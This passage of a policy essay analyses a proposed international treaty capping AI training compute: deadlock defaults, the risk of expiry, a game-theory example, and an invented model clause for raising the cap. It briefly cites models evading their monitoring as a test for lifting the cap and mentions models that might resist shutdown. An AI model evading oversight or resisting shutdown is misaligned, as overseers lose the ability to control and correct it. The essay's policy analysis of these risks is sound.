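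The plan acknowledges what nobody knows yet and assigns someone to find out. But five years is a long time to leave the rest of the agreement unchanged. If the FLOP cap stayed constant, better algorithms could raise effective compute more than a hundredfold before the parties had agreed on any condition for letting it grow.

### Who gains if the parties cannot agree

The agreement expires if the parties can't agree on anything, so deadlock favours whoever wants the cap to end. That might be the leader, if it is confident of winning a race, or a follower that has spent the five years stockpiling chips.

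The threat of expiry would also weaken any conditions the parties did agree on. Suppose a cautious government wants the cap to rise only if models evade their monitoring in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials, while a government in a hurry would rather let the agreement lapse than accept anything stricter than 1 in 50. If the cautious government thinks a weak test is better than none, the two will probably settle near 1 in 50.

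Deadlock could happen even if no party acts strategically. China and NATO's 32 members make 33 parties. If each had a 98% chance of accepting a given set of conditions, and they decided independently, the chance that all would accept is about 51%. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of the parties could decide instead, which would make agreement more likely. But the subset would almost certainly include the United States and China, whose disagreement matters most.

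Keeping the cap in place until the parties agreed would only shift the advantage to governments that wanted delay. They could reject every condition, much as governments did over whaling.

A better default would give neither side what it wants. If the parties failed to agree, the organisation's own proposal could apply for two years and permit at most one small increase. A government in a hurry could no longer remove the cap by waiting, and a cautious one couldn't freeze it. Both would then try to influence the organisation, so its appointments would become the main dispute. The appointments would also have to be made early. Finke sets no date for them within the five years, so a party that wanted deadlock could delay them until year four.

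### Is detail false precision?

The lifting conditions in MIRI's draft are tentative, and some of its defenders regard anything more detailed today as false precision. They would leave the decision to people who know more. They have a good case about thresholds. A figure in a treaty looks more scientific than it is, and companies will build their plans around it. The 2016 list also suggests that careful experts can miss what matters most. But later officials will be better informed and may not have better motives. If the treaty also leaves open who decides and what happens by default, the strongest governments will settle both once they know which answers suit them.

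A law can set a number and still allow it to be revised. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and it allows the European Commission to change the figure as technology develops.

The opposing argument is that states won't join an agreement they can't see a way out of. An example from Carlsmith helps show when this is true. A country that rushes to build superintelligence first faces a 50% risk of extinction. If it and its rival both go slowly, the eventual risk is 10%. Suppose, using invented values, that the country values a future it leads at 100, a shared future at 60, a permanent halt at 30 and extinction at 0. If its rival holds back, rushing is worth 50 to the country and going slowly is worth 54, so it should go slowly. But going slowly is worth 54 only if the halt eventually ends and gives both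 countries a chance at the shared future. If the halt might be permanent, joining the agreement is better than rushing only if the chance that the halt ends is above about 83%.

The result depends heavily on how bad the government thinks extinction would be. If it puts extinction at −100 instead of 0, rushing is worth nothing to it, and even a permanent halt is better. Frightened governments might therefore sign without an exit. Governments that are only worried would want one, and there are probably more of these at the moment. They need a believable chance that the cap will rise, and a numerical test can't give them that if everybody expects the test to be wrong.

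### A model clause

The following clause is invented. Words in italics must be left open at signing, and the parties can agree on everything else now.

> 1. No party may train an AI system with more than 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, measured from the date of signature.
> 2. A Standards Panel of fifteen members takes office within six months. The United States appoints five members, China appoints five, and the other parties jointly appoint five.
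> 3. Within three years the Panel adopts, by ten votes, a test for the first increase. The test compares *a quantity to be determined* with *a threshold to be determined*, using *a method to be determined*. Inspectors must also have detected 45 of 46 planted violations.
> 4. The Council may replace the test within 180 days by a two-thirds vote. If it does not, the Panel's test applies for two years.
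> 5. If the Inspectorate finds that the strongest permitted models pass, the cap triples once.
> 6. If the Panel cannot agree on a test, the cap stays. The Panel publishes what is missing and tries again every year.
> 7. A party may withdraw by giving four months' notice and stating its reasons.
> 8. The cap ends only by a new agreement, on *conditions to be determined*.

Like the entry for halon-2402, each blank in paragraph 3 has a known place in a formula and a body responsible for filling it. The parties can write the planted violations into the agreement today as a necessary condition, because they test the inspectors and don't depend on progress in alignment. Paragraph 8 has no responsible body or deadline, because nobody can yet say who should judge models that might resist being shut down.

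Paragraph 6 allows for three years of research producing no sound test. A government that wants delay could try to bring about that outcome, and its five appointees would need only one more vote to block a test. The yearly reports would at least make it harder to pass off obstruction as scientific doubt.

The two largest parties might object most to paragraph 4, because either could stop a test it considered reckless only by persuading the Council to replace the test or by leaving. They might sign more readily if each had a veto, but either could then keep the cap in place by rejecting every test the Panel wrote.
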